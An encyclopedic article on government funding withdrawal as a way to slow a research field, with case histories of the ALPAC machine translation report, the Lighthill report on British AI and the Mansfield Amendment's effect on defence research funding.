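# Withdrawing government research funding as a way to slow a field

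## How a government can slow a field by ceasing to pay for it

Governments pay for a large part of scientific research. In a funding withdrawal, a government stops paying for a line of research but leaves it legal, so anyone who can find other money may continue. The United States has withdrawn money from machine translation, artificial intelligence (AI), research on human embryos, a giant particle collider and experiments that could make viruses more dangerous. Britain withdrew money from AI in the 1970s. In a few of these cases the government meant to slow the field, but more often officials had come to doubt that the work was worth the money. How much a field then slows depends largely on how much of its money came from government and whether anyone else makes up the loss.

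### How public money reaches a laboratory

Most of the well-documented cases are American, and the United States has no central research fund. As the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* (2026) explains, each agency draws up its own research budget, the White House budget office revises it, and the president sends the result to Congress as a request. Congress then passes yearly spending laws, called appropriations, which give each agency "budget authority", or permission to make financial commitments. The agency mostly commits the money through grants, which support work scientists have proposed, and contracts, which buy work the agency wants done. According to Instrument Business Outlook's *Federal R&D Obligations for the NIH Decline in FY24*, the commitment is officially called an "obligation" and the later payment an "outlay", and one obligation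 may cover several years of work.

Much of the US government's research money goes to its own laboratories and the research centres it finances. The government paid for $142 billion of research and development in 2023, in 2017 dollars. Of that, $61 billion went to these laboratories and centres, $44 billion to universities and $27 billion to companies, according to *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023* from NCSES, the government's statistics office for science. The Defense Department accounted for half of all federal research and development money in fiscal year 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

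A proposed cut is weak evidence that a field lost anything. For fiscal year 2026 the president asked Congress to cut the research budget of the National Science Foundation (NSF), a main funder of university science, by 55 percent, and that of the National Institutes of Health, which pays for medical research, by 41 percent. Congress cut the first by 3 percent and raised the second by 1 percent. Planned increases may not happen either. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)* records that an earlier Congress had authorised $17.8 billion for the NSF for that year, more than four times what the president requested, but the agency cannot spend authorised money until Congress appropriates it.

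Funding can also stop after Congress has appropriated it. The Congressional Research Service noted reports in 2026 of terminated grants and frozen funds. The Impoundment Control Act limits the executive's power to withhold money that Congress has provided, as the Service's *Congress's Power Over Appropriations* explains.

### Four forms of withdrawal

The least formal way to withdraw funding is through a negative review. A government asks experts whether a field deserves its support, they say it does not, and officials stop renewing grants. The ALPAC report on machine translation and the Lighthill report on British AI are the standard examples. A review has no legal force, so it slows a field only as far as funders choose to act on it, and they can change their minds without asking a legislature.

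A second form restricts what a particular agency may fund. The Mansfield Amendment, for example, confined the Defense Department to research with a direct military purpose. Since American research money comes from many agencies, the others can take over the work that one agency may no longer fund, if they have the budget and the interest. The executive branch can also restrict funding across several agencies, as it did in 2014 when it paused funding for certain virus experiments.

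Congress can also attach a rider, a condition in a spending bill that forbids using the money for a named purpose. The Dickey-Wicker rider on embryo research is the main example. House and Senate rules discourage lawmakers from making policy in spending bills, but Saturno (2023) explains in *Limitations in Appropriations Measures* that riders are an exception because Congress has no duty to fund an activity it has authorised. The wording has to be negative. In a bill to fund fortifications for fiscal year 1910, the chair rejected an amendment requiring that all material be made in America, but allowed a rewritten version that barred spending on anything except American goods. A rider may deny money entirely ("none of the funds") or set a ceiling. Either way, it normally lapses with the bill that carries it, so its supporters have to get it into the next one.

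Finally, a government can cancel one large project, as Congress did with the Superconducting Super Collider. This method suits fields that depend on a single machine or programme, because one vote can end the project. To cut off a field funded by hundreds of small grants, officials must refuse money repeatedly.

### The difference from a ban

A scientist who loses a government grant may look for another funder, but a ban makes the work illegal no matter who funds it. The New Atlantis' *Stem Cell Research Funding* observes that the central federal question about embryonic stem cell research in the United States was always whether the government would fund it, and hardly ever whether it was legal.

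Mother Jones' *Regulating the Researchers* (1998) describes both the withholding of government funding and a proposed criminal ban. Gearhart, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, was financing embryonic cell work from private sources, including a licensing deal with the company Geron. Meanwhile, a Senate bill proposed prison for scientists who practised somatic cell nuclear transfer, a technique that could lead to cloning. Geron's money made up for the lack of government funding, but it would not have helped against a criminal ban.

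American courts also treat refusing to fund research very differently from restricting it directly. The leading decision is *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), in which the U.S. Supreme Court upheld rules that kept federally funded family-planning projects from counselling patients about abortion. The Court reasoned that the government had "merely chosen to fund one activity" and not another. In *Harris v. McRae* (1980), the Court had upheld a rider that denied federal health money for certain abortions, because it left a poor woman with at least the choices she would have had without any subsidy. Neither case concerned research, but the reasoning carries over easily enough, since nobody has a right to a grant. Direct controls on research are harder to defend in court. *Governing AI R&D* (2025), a study of how American law might constrain dangerous AI, concludes that government classification of AI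 research would be a classic "prior restraint", meaning censorship before publication, which the courts seldom allow.

Withdrawing funding is easier to defend in court than a ban, and probably easier to enforce, because officials do not need to inspect private laboratories to check that the government is not paying for the research. However, it does little to restrain people who do not want the government's money.

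### Restraint, merit, mission and cost

Governments withdraw research money for different reasons, and the reason affects what anyone can learn from the result. Sometimes a government thinks the work is wrong or dangerous and wants less of it. In other cases it judges that the research is making little progress, that another agency should be responsible for it even if it is good, or that it costs too much.

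Suppose reviewers call a field stuck, its funders leave, and little happens in it for ten years. The cut may have caused the lull, or the reviewers may have been right and little would have happened anyway. Measuring the cut's effect requires estimating how the field would have developed with its funding intact. When funders cut a field over its merit, a simple before-and-after comparison will tend to exaggerate the damage. This bias is smaller when the cut is meant to restrain a thriving field, but a thriving field is also more likely to attract new funders.

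The motives are hard to separate. In *Paths Untaken*, an essay on the legal site Verfassungsblog, Maas (2022) examines technologies that governments and others abandoned or left unbuilt. Maas attributes some of these decisions to a belief that the technology would not work or would cost too much, and others to infighting or diplomatic haggling. Maas sees real concern about risks, treaties or public pressure in only a few. Maas also warns against assuming in hindsight that an abandoned technology was never viable just because nobody built it.

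### How much spending falls, and for how long

Call the public share *s*: the fraction of a field's total spending that comes from government. Call *r* the fraction of the lost public money that other payers replace. If the government stops paying altogether, the field loses *s* and gets back *rs*, so total spending falls by the fraction

*s*(1 − *r*).

A hypothetical field spends 100 units a year, 90 of them public. If the government withdraws all of its funding and charities and companies replace a tenth of it, spending falls by 81 units, to 19. If only 10 units were public and others again replaced a tenth, the same withdrawal would cut spending by 9 units, to 91. If the government stops only some of its payments, *s* stands for the part it stops.

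The government's share of research funding depends heavily on which research is counted. NCSES estimates that the federal government funded $148 billion of the $792 billion spent on American research and development in 2024, or about 19 percent. FASEB's *Washington Update*, the newsletter of a federation of biology societies, puts the federal share of basic research alone at 40.6 percent. NCSES also reports that federally funded research and development fell from 1.86 percent of American economic output in 1964 to 0.63 percent in 2024, while business spending grew. Lessons from the 1960s and 1970s therefore come from a period when federal money made up a much larger share of research funding.

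When a government withdraws funding, research can move to places that still fund it, so the country may lose a lot of research while the world loses little. By FASEB's figures, the United States accounts for about 29 percent of the world's research and development spending. American federal money makes up only about 5 or 6 percent of the world total, so withdrawing all of it without replacement would reduce world spending by no more than that.

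The second calculation turns a fall in spending into a delay. Let a field's spending grow at a continuous rate *g*, so that after *t* years it has multiplied by e^(*gt*). A lasting cut removes a fraction *f* of spending, and growth then continues at the old rate from the lower level. To get back to where it was, spending has to multiply by 1/(1 − *f*), and at rate *g* this takes

−ln(1 − *f*) / *g* years.

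The field reaches every later level of spending with the same delay. A cut of one half delays it by exactly one doubling time. The delays for the two invented fields above, with the one-half cut between them, are as follows.

| Lasting cut in total spending | *g* = 0.05 a year | *g* = 0.10 a year | Spending doubles every year (*g* ≈ 0.69) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 1.9 years | 11 months | 7 weeks |
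| 50% | 13.9 years | 6.9 years | 1 year |
| 81% | 33.2 years | 16.6 years | 2.4 years |

The delay from a funding cut depends as much on how fast the field's spending is growing as on the size of the cut. If a field loses four fifths of its money but its spending doubles every year, it is back at its old level in under two and a half years. A slow-growing field that loses the same fraction needs a generation. If spending is not growing at all, it never returns to its old level.

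The figures in the table assume a lasting cut. If the government restores the money after three years and spending returns to its old path, spending reaches each level at most three years late. Replacement funding may also take time to organise, so *r* can be near zero in the first year and much higher by the fifth. If progress depends more on the accumulated stock of research than on the current year's budget, the delay starts at zero on the day of the cut and gradually rises towards the figure in the table.

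These calculations measure only money, but a field also depends on people and equipment. Some researchers who leave do not return when the grants do. FASEB reports that federal agencies supported about 14 percent of American graduate students in science, engineering and health in 2024, so a cut also affects people who would have worked in a field ten years later. *Innovation Lightbulb*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns of weakened "talent pipelines" and of foreign competitors courting scientists trained in the United States. A laboratory that has scrapped its equipment also cannot resume work at its old level as soon as its budget is restored. Such losses can lower *g*, which makes the true delay longer than the formula gives.

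More money does not reliably produce more ideas either. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, recalls that Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928 but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, a delay that no one could have predicted from research spending. Which research gets funded can matter as much as the total spent. Maas mentions the possibility that neural networks, the approach behind today's AI, were delayed by decades because early attention and money had gone to symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and symbols.

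### Why people who study slowing AI look at these cases

Grace's essay argues that people who fear advanced AI had been too quick to dismiss slowing it down. Grace first uses "slowing down" to mean a general loss of speed, such as a decline in AI funding would cause, and suggests persuading funders, among others. Past declines in funding are therefore an obvious place to look for evidence. An *AI winter* is a period in which funding for AI research, and confidence in it, are said to have fallen sharply. The usual dates are the mid-1970s and the late 1980s.

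AI Impacts, a research group that Grace helped to found, has compiled a list of technologies that somebody had a large incentive to pursue but did not. The list, *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, last edited in 2023, includes "AI winters" as a plausible case that the group had not investigated. AI winters also fall outside the group's main category, because its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which someone gave up a gain out of concern for harm to others, and a funder who leaves because the research looks unpromising has not done that. The group had investigated geoengineering, nuclear power and trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test vaccines. *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* identifies social norms and regulation as the main obstacles to these, and none of the three is a case of funding withdrawal.

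Maas's catalogue includes one such case, the end of Strategic Computing. *Computer technology*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes this as a ten-year, billion-dollar programme in machine intelligence at DARPA, the US Defense Department's advanced research agency. According to Maas, DARPA dropped the programme in the early 1990s and moved the money to more applied computing. Maas counted about 160 candidate cases in all and said that many needed much more analysis. A forum version of the essay, *The history, epistemology and strategy of technological restraint*, adds that Maas did not yet think restraint was warranted as a strategy for AI. *Restricting dangerous research*, a post on the forum LessWrong, goes further and proposes that the US government could pause funding for AI research it considers dangerous, on the model of the 2014 virus pause.

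In an online exchange about slowing technology, one commenter offered the space industry as proof that the world already knows how to slow a technology, saying it was only now catching up with where it stood fifty years earlier. Another objected bluntly that this was basically "un-investment", which nobody could easily do with AI. Maas argues more generally that restraint has been easier when a single institution owned a technology, or when developing it took a long time and offered no profit along the way, and that AI fits neither description well. In the notation above, a field with one dominant public funder has a high *s*, and a field with nothing to sell for years has a low *r*. If the objection is right, AI now has a low *s* and a high *r*, whatever was true when defence agencies paid for most of it.

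## Two expert reviews: ALPAC on machine translation and Lighthill on British AI

The two best-known negative reviews in computing appeared in 1966 and 1973. In the first, an American committee called ALPAC reviewed machine translation, the attempt to translate human languages by computer. In the second, the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed artificial intelligence in British universities.

### The ALPAC committee

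American machine translation grew out of government money and a wish to read Soviet science. In January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University publicly demonstrated a system that translated 49 hand-picked Russian sentences using a vocabulary of 250 words and six grammar rules. *Machine translation over fifty years* (Hutchins, 2001) credits the demonstration with little scientific value but says it helped bring in large-scale funding. The money came from the Defense Department, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the NSF. By 1962, 12 of the 48 groups working on machine translation worldwide were American, according to *Automatic Translation of Languages Since 1960* (Josselson, 1971). Josselson ran one of the American groups, at Wayne State University in Detroit.

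In October 1963 the director of the NSF, on behalf of all three sponsors, asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice. The Academy set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) under John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. Hutchins (1996) points out in *ALPAC* that two of its members, David Hays and Anthony Oettinger, had worked on machine translation and lost faith in it. The committee published its report, *Language and Machines*, in November 1966.

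An agency could support this research because it was intellectually challenging and broadly relevant to the agency's mission, or because it promised to save money or meet a practical need soon. The committee decided early on that most of the sponsors' motives had been practical and judged the work on that basis, which settled much of the result. It then found that the government had no shortage of translations. The Joint Publications Research Service (JPRS), a federal translation office, had about 4,000 translators under contract and used some 300 of them in an average month. The whole government spent only about $13 million a year on translation, and the committee saw no reason to spend heavily on mechanising so small a trade.

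### Cost, speed and quality

Much of ALPAC's evidence came from the Air Force's Foreign Technology Division in Ohio, whose Russian-English system had become fully operational in February 1964. The machine translated about 100,000 Russian words a day, but people then had to correct the output, a step called postediting. ALPAC compared this operation with human translation.

| Method | Cost per 1,000 words | Time |
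|---|---|---|
| Air Force machine output, postedited | $36 (Russian words) | 109 days on average, 44 if urgent |
| Air Force staff translators | $40 (Russian words) | not given |
| Air Force outside contractors | $33 (Russian words) | usually 65 days, plus 1.3 days per 1,000 words |
| JPRS | $16 (English words) | 15 days for 50 pages |

The machine did even worse than the table suggests, because its $36 excluded overhead and the cost of the equipment, while the JPRS price included overhead. But Russian has no articles, so an English translation usually has more words than the original, which narrows the gap a little. A faster computer would hardly have helped, because postediting and reassembling the pages with their figures and equations made up over 70 percent of the cost.

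An agency could save that money by giving readers the raw machine output, but in tests on physics texts, people reading it were 21 percent slower than people reading human translations, and their comprehension was 29 percent lower. With postedited output, comprehension was still 13 percent lower in physics and 23 percent lower in the earth sciences.

The committee also worked out when raw output was worth having. If it saves *S* dollars in translation costs but takes up an extra *t* dollars of each reader's time, human translation is cheaper for *n* readers when *nt* is greater than *S*. As Hutchins recounts, the committee assumed that raw output took twice as long to read and put the break-even point at about 20 readers. That assumption came from a different experiment than the physics tests, in which readers were only 21 percent slower. Using the physics figure would make the break-even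 point four or five times higher, though those readers also understood less.

In a smaller comparison, seven editors ranked ten translations without knowing their sources. The five from JPRS averaged 470 points out of a possible 700, and the four postedited machine translations averaged 355. By the committee's statistical test, the difference between the two averages could have been due to chance. The editors ranked an unedited human draft last.

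ALPAC defined machine translation as going from source text to useful translation with no human editing. It concluded that nobody had yet translated general scientific text by machine in this sense, and that there was no immediate prospect of it.

Critics objected to ALPAC's standard as much as to its data. According to Josselson, Friedrich Krollmann, who directed the translation service of the West German armed forces, complained that only six of the report's 124 pages dealt with the state of machine translation and that the samples were out of date. A Soviet journal replied that the findings might fit American conditions but did not apply to the Soviet Union. Nelson (1967), reporting for *Science*, found 16 to 20 scientists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory who had regularly used unedited machine translations over two years and were satisfied with them. The translations cost no less than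 human ones there but arrived much sooner. Much of the dispute was over whether a rough translation counted as useful, as it often did for a physicist who wanted to know what a Russian paper was about.

ALPAC still wanted the government to fund practical aids to human translators, such as automatic glossaries, and to support computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, as a science. Pierce suggested $2.5 to $3 million a year for work at four or five centres. This would have been more than the sponsors had spent on machine translation, which was roughly $20 million over ten years, or $2 million a year. Pierce drew up the figure because of a fear that the report, read alone, would lead agencies to drop computational linguistics as well. According to Slocum (1985), in *Machine Translation*, long-term funding for computational linguistics did fall, even though the agencies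 adopted the rest of the committee's advice.

### The money before and after 1966

ALPAC put government support for machine translation up to 1965 at $19.8 million: $11.9 million from the Defense Department, $6.6 million from the NSF and $1.3 million from the CIA. Hutchins thinks American research received about $12 to $13 million of this, because the total includes a British group, a linguistics project at the University of Pennsylvania that few people counted as machine translation, and a good deal of computer equipment for the Air Force.

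Some sponsors appear to have been losing interest before the ALPAC report. Air Force spending rose from $400,000 in 1956 to $1.5 million in 1959, then fell to $561,000 in 1962. It jumped to $2 million in 1964, the year the Ohio system became fully operational, and dropped to $680,000 a year later. Nelson wrote that sponsoring agencies had been growing more pessimistic and cutting back for four or five years before the report. Projects at the universities of Washington and Michigan ended in 1962 and Harvard's in 1964, and Hutchins says that Georgetown's received no funding after 1963. The NSF was slower to withdraw, and its grants to Harvard grew from $14,150 in early 1958 to $240,500 in 1964. The report therefore sped up a withdrawal that had begun at some agencies and spread it to others.

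After 1966 the decline is easier to trace in the number of projects than in dollars. According to Slocum, the United States had three government-funded projects left by 1973 and none by late 1975. The University of Texas lost its Air Force money in 1975, according to Hutchins (1990), but received government support again from 1977 to 1980. The government continued to use machine translation even after it stopped funding most of the research. In 1970 the Air Force replaced its old system with Systran, developed by Peter Toma, a former member of the Georgetown project.

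The report also damaged the field's reputation. Slocum, in *Later Years*, a memoir of running the Texas project from 1979, recalls that language researchers blamed machine translation for cuts to their own grants and would not discuss it in polite company. When Slocum presented a first paper on the subject in 1980, a married couple spent the question period screaming at the speaker. Slocum had trained in a neighbouring field but had barely heard of machine translation before taking the job. A new grant could not quickly make up for a generation of students who had never learned about the subject.

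### Who carried on, and how the field revived

Machine translation continued in places that needed translations between other languages. Canada's bilingual policy created more work than its translators could do, and in 1970 a group in Montreal began building an English-French system. Its success was Météo, which started translating weather forecasts in 1976. Forecasts use few words and simple sentences. When the group tried aircraft manuals, its system couldn't handle the long strings of nouns, and the project ended in 1981. Grenoble had been working on Russian-French translation since 1960, and a group at Saarbrücken in West Germany started in 1967. The European Commission bought an English-French version of Systran in 1976. Hutchins (2014) describes how, from the mid-1970s, administrative and commercial demand in Europe, Canada and Japan grew beyond what traditional translation services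 could handle.

Private money was slow to replace government funding in the United States. The German company Siemens began funding the Texas group in 1978, and two small American firms, Weidner and ALPS, released systems for small computers in 1981 and 1983. Hutchins dates the next real change of method to 1989, when a group at IBM's laboratory in Yorktown Heights, New York, revived the idea of translating by statistics. Until then, researchers had mostly written rules of grammar and vocabulary by hand, but the IBM group used almost none. It used a computer to estimate, from the English and French versions of the Canadian parliament's proceedings, how likely each word in one language was to correspond to each word in the other.

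Suppose the record pairs "the house" with "la maison" and "the flower" with "la fleur". At first "the" could match any of the three French words. But "la" appears in both pairs, so the program gives that match a higher probability, which leaves "maison" for "house" and "fleur" for "flower". With enough sentences, the computer builds its own dictionary. Almost half of the phrases the IBM system translated either matched the official version exactly or gave the same sense in slightly different words, which surprised most researchers. The new approach came from a company laboratory but relied on text that Canada had paid people to translate. By 1996 DARPA was again supporting American research on machine translation, according to Hutchins.

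### How much time the United States lost

The gap in government funding lasted about twenty years, with a short break around 1977 to 1980. Research of any kind was absent for only a little over ten years, since Siemens and the small firms had arrived by the early 1980s. Hutchins also describes the report as virtually ending American research for more than a decade.

The delay to translation itself was probably much shorter. Groups elsewhere that kept their funding show roughly what the Americans might have achieved. The Grenoble group had to abandon its first approach in the 1970s, and its second system never went into regular use. Eurotra, a large project funded by the European Communities in the 1980s, ended without an operational system. Troike (1976), in *The Future of MT*, thought that ALPAC's conclusion was not strictly justified but called the cut timely, because the existing programmes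 had largely exhausted the possibilities then open to them. Statistical translation also needed large amounts of machine-readable text, which hardly existed in 1966.

Some evidence suggests that continued funding could have sped up progress. Researchers at the RAND Corporation had used statistics on Russian physics texts in the 1950s, so a well-funded American group might have returned to statistical methods before 1989. With funding from Siemens, the Texas project went from a useless old program in 1979 to a full production prototype in 1984, which suggests that five years of steady funding could produce results even with rule-based methods. A reasonable guess is that the withdrawal deprived the United States of ten to twenty years of research and delayed good general-purpose translation by a few years at most.

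### Lighthill's survey of AI

British AI was in a similar position, because university scientists depended mainly on one public body, the Science Research Council. The two largest AI groups were at Edinburgh and Sussex. Donald Michie, the best-known figure at Edinburgh, ran large projects and attracted a lot of publicity. The university wanted the Council to buy it a DEC-10, the American computer most US AI researchers used. James Fleck, who studied the field's development, found that Edinburgh departments with heavy teaching loads resented the AI group for doing mostly research.

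In September 1971 the Council's chairman, Brian Flowers, wrote to James Lighthill, an expert on fluid flow who held the Lucasian chair of applied mathematics at Cambridge. Lighthill had not worked in AI. He spent 39 working days on the survey, charged £491.40 for it, and finished it in July 1972. The Council published it the next year with several replies, in a volume now generally known as the Lighthill report (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues (1973), in *Lighthill Report*).

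Lighthill sorted AI into three categories. Category A was advanced automation, such as machines that read print, recognise speech, prove theorems or assemble products. Category C was the use of computers to study the central nervous system in people and animals. He saw respectable progress in both, though less than researchers had promised. Category B was the "bridge" between them, which he identified with building robots. He used "robot" to mean a device or program that copies some human ability without doing a useful job, for instance by playing chess or stacking blocks on an imaginary table. Lighthill thought such work could be justified only by what it contributed to A and C, and that it had contributed little. He expected the field to break up over the next 25 years, with the useful parts joining engineering, psychology and biology. He considered machine translation the worst disappointment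 in automation and cited the 1966 ALPAC report.

Lighthill's main technical argument concerned the *combinatorial explosion*, the way the number of possibilities multiplies as a problem grows. If a program has *b* choices at each step and plans *d* steps ahead, there are *b*^*d* possible plans. With ten choices and ten steps there are ten billion plans, and a computer that checks a million a second needs just under three hours. With fifteen steps it needs about 32 years. A computer a thousand times faster could handle only three more steps in the same time, so better hardware would not make the method workable.

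Programs avoid the explosion by ignoring most of the choices. If good rules of thumb, or *heuristics*, cut the ten choices at each step to three, only about 14 million fifteen-step plans remain, and the same computer can check them in 14 seconds. Lighthill accepted that this worked, but argued that people had supplied the rules. He wrote that chess programs played about as well as an English county club player because of human knowledge of the game and the machine's speed. He saw no sign of a general-purpose problem-solving program.

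### The replies

Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, answered in the same volume that B should stand for basic research, aimed at finding out what mechanisms can produce intelligent behaviour. Sutherland doubted that categories A and C could flourish without it. McCarthy, at Stanford, made much the same objection in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*. Lighthill's categories left out what McCarthy considered the field's main scientific work, the study of how problems can be solved, whether by an animal, a person or a machine. McCarthy added that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, and that "heuristic" normally meant a device for reducing it.

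This is a good reply to the charge that AI researchers had overlooked the problem, but it does not show that anyone had solved it, and McCarthy did not claim that anyone had. He called the field only moderately successful so far and complained that too many researchers got a computer to do something new and then reported it without explaining how the program worked.

Michie complained for years that Lighthill was unqualified, had worked too fast and had consulted too few AI experts, especially abroad. Lighthill's acknowledgements do include several leading Americans, among them McCarthy and Marvin Minsky. In June 1973 Michie, McCarthy and the psychologist Richard Gregory debated Lighthill before television cameras at the Royal Institution in London.

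Michie had better reason to doubt the inquiry's independence. In *What is science for?*, Agar (2020) drew on both men's private papers and found that the Council had given Lighthill preliminary guidance on the direction of his apparently independent report. Agar also found that Lighthill had believed throughout his career that the best research is closely tied to practical problems. Lighthill had once held back a paper on aircraft noise for sixteen months to rewrite it so that engine designers could follow it. That outlook would have made category B hard for him to defend.

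Two details in Agar cast some doubt on the judgement. Michie's group had practical connections, including a company that sold software for a programming language developed at Edinburgh. And Lighthill's map of the field closely resembles a dumbbell-shaped one that Michie had drawn for the Council years earlier, with automation at one end, the nervous system at the other and a question mark on the bar between them. Agar concludes that Lighthill must have taken it from Michie, directly or indirectly.

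### What Britain lost

The published survey did not include costed recommendations or Lighthill's comments on particular British groups. It supported work in categories A and C and left decisions on individual grants to the Council. The evidence of harm is more about lost confidence than lost funding. An editorial overview of the Lighthill report describes a massive loss of confidence in AI among British academics and at the Council that lasted almost a decade. Lighthill's criticism did the most damage to basic work on robots and language, and nobody tried to start another major AI programme until 1982.

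The trouble was centred on Edinburgh, though some of it was older than the report. Lighthill later blamed the difficulties there for the departures of Gregory and of Christopher Longuet-Higgins, who had worked on machine intelligence and perception. But Gregory was already at Bristol when Lighthill began consulting people, and Longuet-Higgins, who left later, stayed in Britain and moved to Sussex. In a 1982 letter defending his work, Lighthill claimed that his report had helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish by allowing the university to reorganise while Michie "moved to the sidelines". A month earlier, Peter Swinnerton-Dyer and Roger Needham, who had broadly agreed with Lighthill in 1973, had recommended a significant upgrading of Edinburgh's staff and facilities, which suggests that the laboratory did not have all it needed.

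Lighthill's report therefore did not end British AI. Research continued, and by the late 1970s Edinburgh had a DEC-10 after all, on which researchers wrote an influential version of the programming language Prolog. The report's effect is also hard to separate from the Council's own wishes. If the Council was already inclined to rein in Edinburgh, it might have refused much of the money without Lighthill, and his survey mainly gave it a respectable reason to do so. American AI lost some defence money in the same years for other reasons, so a British laboratory could not easily turn to the United States for help.

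Public funding for AI returned under a new name, "intelligent knowledge-based systems", meaning programs that reason from a store of expert knowledge. The Council, by then the Science and Engineering Research Council, held a review meeting on the subject in September 1982 and accepted the meeting's findings. The subject became part of the Alvey Programme, a British government programme in advanced computing that began in 1983. By then, Britain had gone about ten years without a major new commitment to AI.

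### One main funder and little to sell

In both countries nearly all of the field's funding was public, so researchers who lost government support had few other sources of money. Lighthill noted that American AI could draw on military agencies, while British researchers had told him that they wanted to keep their work civilian. Private funding also replaced little of the lost support at first, because neither field had much that a company could sell. When ALPAC asked experts from IBM and another computer firm, Bunker-Ramo, whether their companies should open a machine translation service, both advised against it. A third company, Itek, opened one in New York, but it closed within months.

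ALPAC and Lighthill judged the fields they reviewed on merit, and neither argued that the work was dangerous. That probably kept replacement funding low for longer, since companies and foundations also have a reason to stay away when eminent scientists say a field is failing. If a government withdrew money because a technology was too powerful, it would give investors no such reason and might even attract them.

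The reports' judgments of the research's merit also held up fairly well for the methods of the time. Good general machine translation did not arrive for decades. Lighthill reported a widespread view that no general, self-organising system able to handle a large body of knowledge would appear in the twentieth century, and none did. Even if the grants had continued, each field would have made little progress in some of the years after its report.

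## The Mansfield Amendment and American defence money for AI

In the 1960s, American AI depended on the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, renamed DARPA in 1972) about as heavily as British AI depended on the Science Research Council. In 1969 Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which limited the kinds of research the whole department could fund. In its first year the amendment cut very little research funding and none of ARPA's, though accounts of an AI winter in the 1970s often count it as a cause. ARPA did become much more demanding over the next six years, for several reasons.

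### ARPA and its four laboratories

Before ARPA opened a computing office in 1962, AI research was small. John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky started their project at MIT in 1957 with a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch machine. ARPA then turned a few such projects into large laboratories, according to *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the National Research Council's history of government support for computing. About a third of MIT's $2.3 million yearly ARPA budget went to AI. The other main centres were Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), a contract research organisation where engineers built the robot Shakey.

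The historian Thomas Haigh, in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* in Communications of the ACM, repeats a report that ARPA spent more on AI than the rest of the world put together. ARPA awarded this money without formal competitions and without asking for specific results. J.C.R. Licklider, the first head of its computing office, had taught at MIT and then worked for a military contractor before joining ARPA. He sent MIT a great deal of money, went back there to run the project he had funded, and later served a second term at ARPA.

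Few other funders could have paid for the work. The NSF made few grants for computing research in the 1950s and 1960s, and IBM, an early supporter, had largely lost interest by about 1960. AI researchers also needed expensive computers and, as in Britain, had little to sell.

### What Congress passed, and when

The amendment is named after Mike Mansfield, the Senate majority leader. It was section 203 of *Public Law 91-121*, which authorised defence research and weapons purchases for fiscal year 1970 and became law on 19 November 1969. The section barred the Department of Defense from spending money authorised by the act on any research project without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". Although it was worded like a rider to an appropriations act, it was part of an authorisation act, which permits spending but does not provide the money.

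The motive for the Mansfield Amendment came from the Vietnam War. The National Research Council describes growing public concern that the military dominated academic science. At MIT, antiwar protests forced Minsky's laboratory to work behind locked doors and barricades. Skinner's *Building the Second Mind, 1961-1980* (2012) recounts that Stanford gave up its ownership of SRI in 1970 over the institute's war work. People with these concerns wanted the military to have less influence over universities, which is different from wanting less science.

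Some in Congress also thought the department was wasting money. *Need to Strengthen Management Control Over the Basic Research Program*, a report by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), quotes a House committee's 1968 complaint about defence studies with no apparent military use. GAO also had doubts about some Air Force grants, including $261,000 for a project on analysing English sentences by computer.

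Congress softened the test within a year. Section 204 of *Public Law 91-441*, enacted on 7 October 1970, required only "a potential relationship to a military function or operation", and left the judgement to the Secretary of Defense. In the next section, Congress called for more government support of basic research, with a larger share of that support going through the NSF.

The statutes show that Congress passed the amendment in 1969, that it covered the whole Defense Department, and that the strict test applied only to money for fiscal year 1970. Haigh dates the amendment to 1973 and describes it as a restriction on ARPA. Congress had relaxed the test more than two years before the Lighthill report appeared, but Haigh's date makes the amendment and the report look like parts of the same setback.

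### The review of 6,600 projects

The department told the Army, Navy, Air Force and its research agencies to check every active project against the new test. Mansfield then asked GAO to find out what they had done. GAO's *Implementation of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act* (1970) gives these results for basic research:

| Organisation | Projects reviewed | Projects disqualified | Fiscal 1970 money in disqualified projects |
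|---|---|---|---|
| Army | 1,579 | 64 | $0.4 million |
| Navy | 2,493 | 219 | $4.6 million |
| Air Force | 1,896 | 151 | $3.9 million |
| Defense Atomic Support Agency | 258 | 0 | $0 |
| ARPA | 403 | 0 | $0 |

The disqualified projects accounted for $8.8 million, or about 2 percent of the $379 million available for basic research that year. The department had already paid out about $6.6 million of that or was spending it on work in its own laboratories, so the immediate cut was only $2.2 million in planned spending.

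The longer-term loss was larger, because the services usually funded a project a little at a time over many years. The 72 disqualified Air Force projects with funding for 1970 had already received nearly $19 million in earlier years, and GAO thought many would probably have received more. Still, if spending had been growing by 5 percent a year, a lasting 2 percent cut would have delayed that growth by less than six months.

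The cuts were uneven. The Air Force disqualified 26 of its 27 nuclear physics projects, saying civilian agencies should fund such work. It also dropped research on a better rabies vaccine and a study of the whistling swan meant to help aircraft avoid the birds. The Navy ended a 14-year project on preventing tooth decay because most sailors did not serve long enough to benefit.

Nobody had defined a "direct and apparent relationship", so whether a project qualified depended on who reviewed it. An Army research office disqualified 28 currently funded projects, and headquarters reinstated half of them. In a sample of 200 Navy physics projects, the first reviewers rejected five and their superiors rejected 47. Officials told GAO that nearly any project could be made to sound relevant to the military with the right wording.

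ARPA seems to have found ways to describe its research as militarily useful. One of its projects, at two universities, was developing computer tools for behavioural scientists and was expected to cost $9.6 million. GAO thought the project might suit the NSF better. In its justification, ARPA suggested that the tools could help officers find suitable harbours on a map, manage spare parts, or work out why a few fighter pilots in Korea had shot down many aircraft while others shot down none.

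The Deputy Secretary of Defense said that section 203 did not change the department's longstanding policy. This was largely true on paper, since a 1954 presidential order had already required agencies to limit their basic research to work closely related to their missions. But the Air Force had interpreted the policy loosely. When Congress required it to review its projects, its Office of Scientific Research disqualified 115, a tenth of those it was funding.

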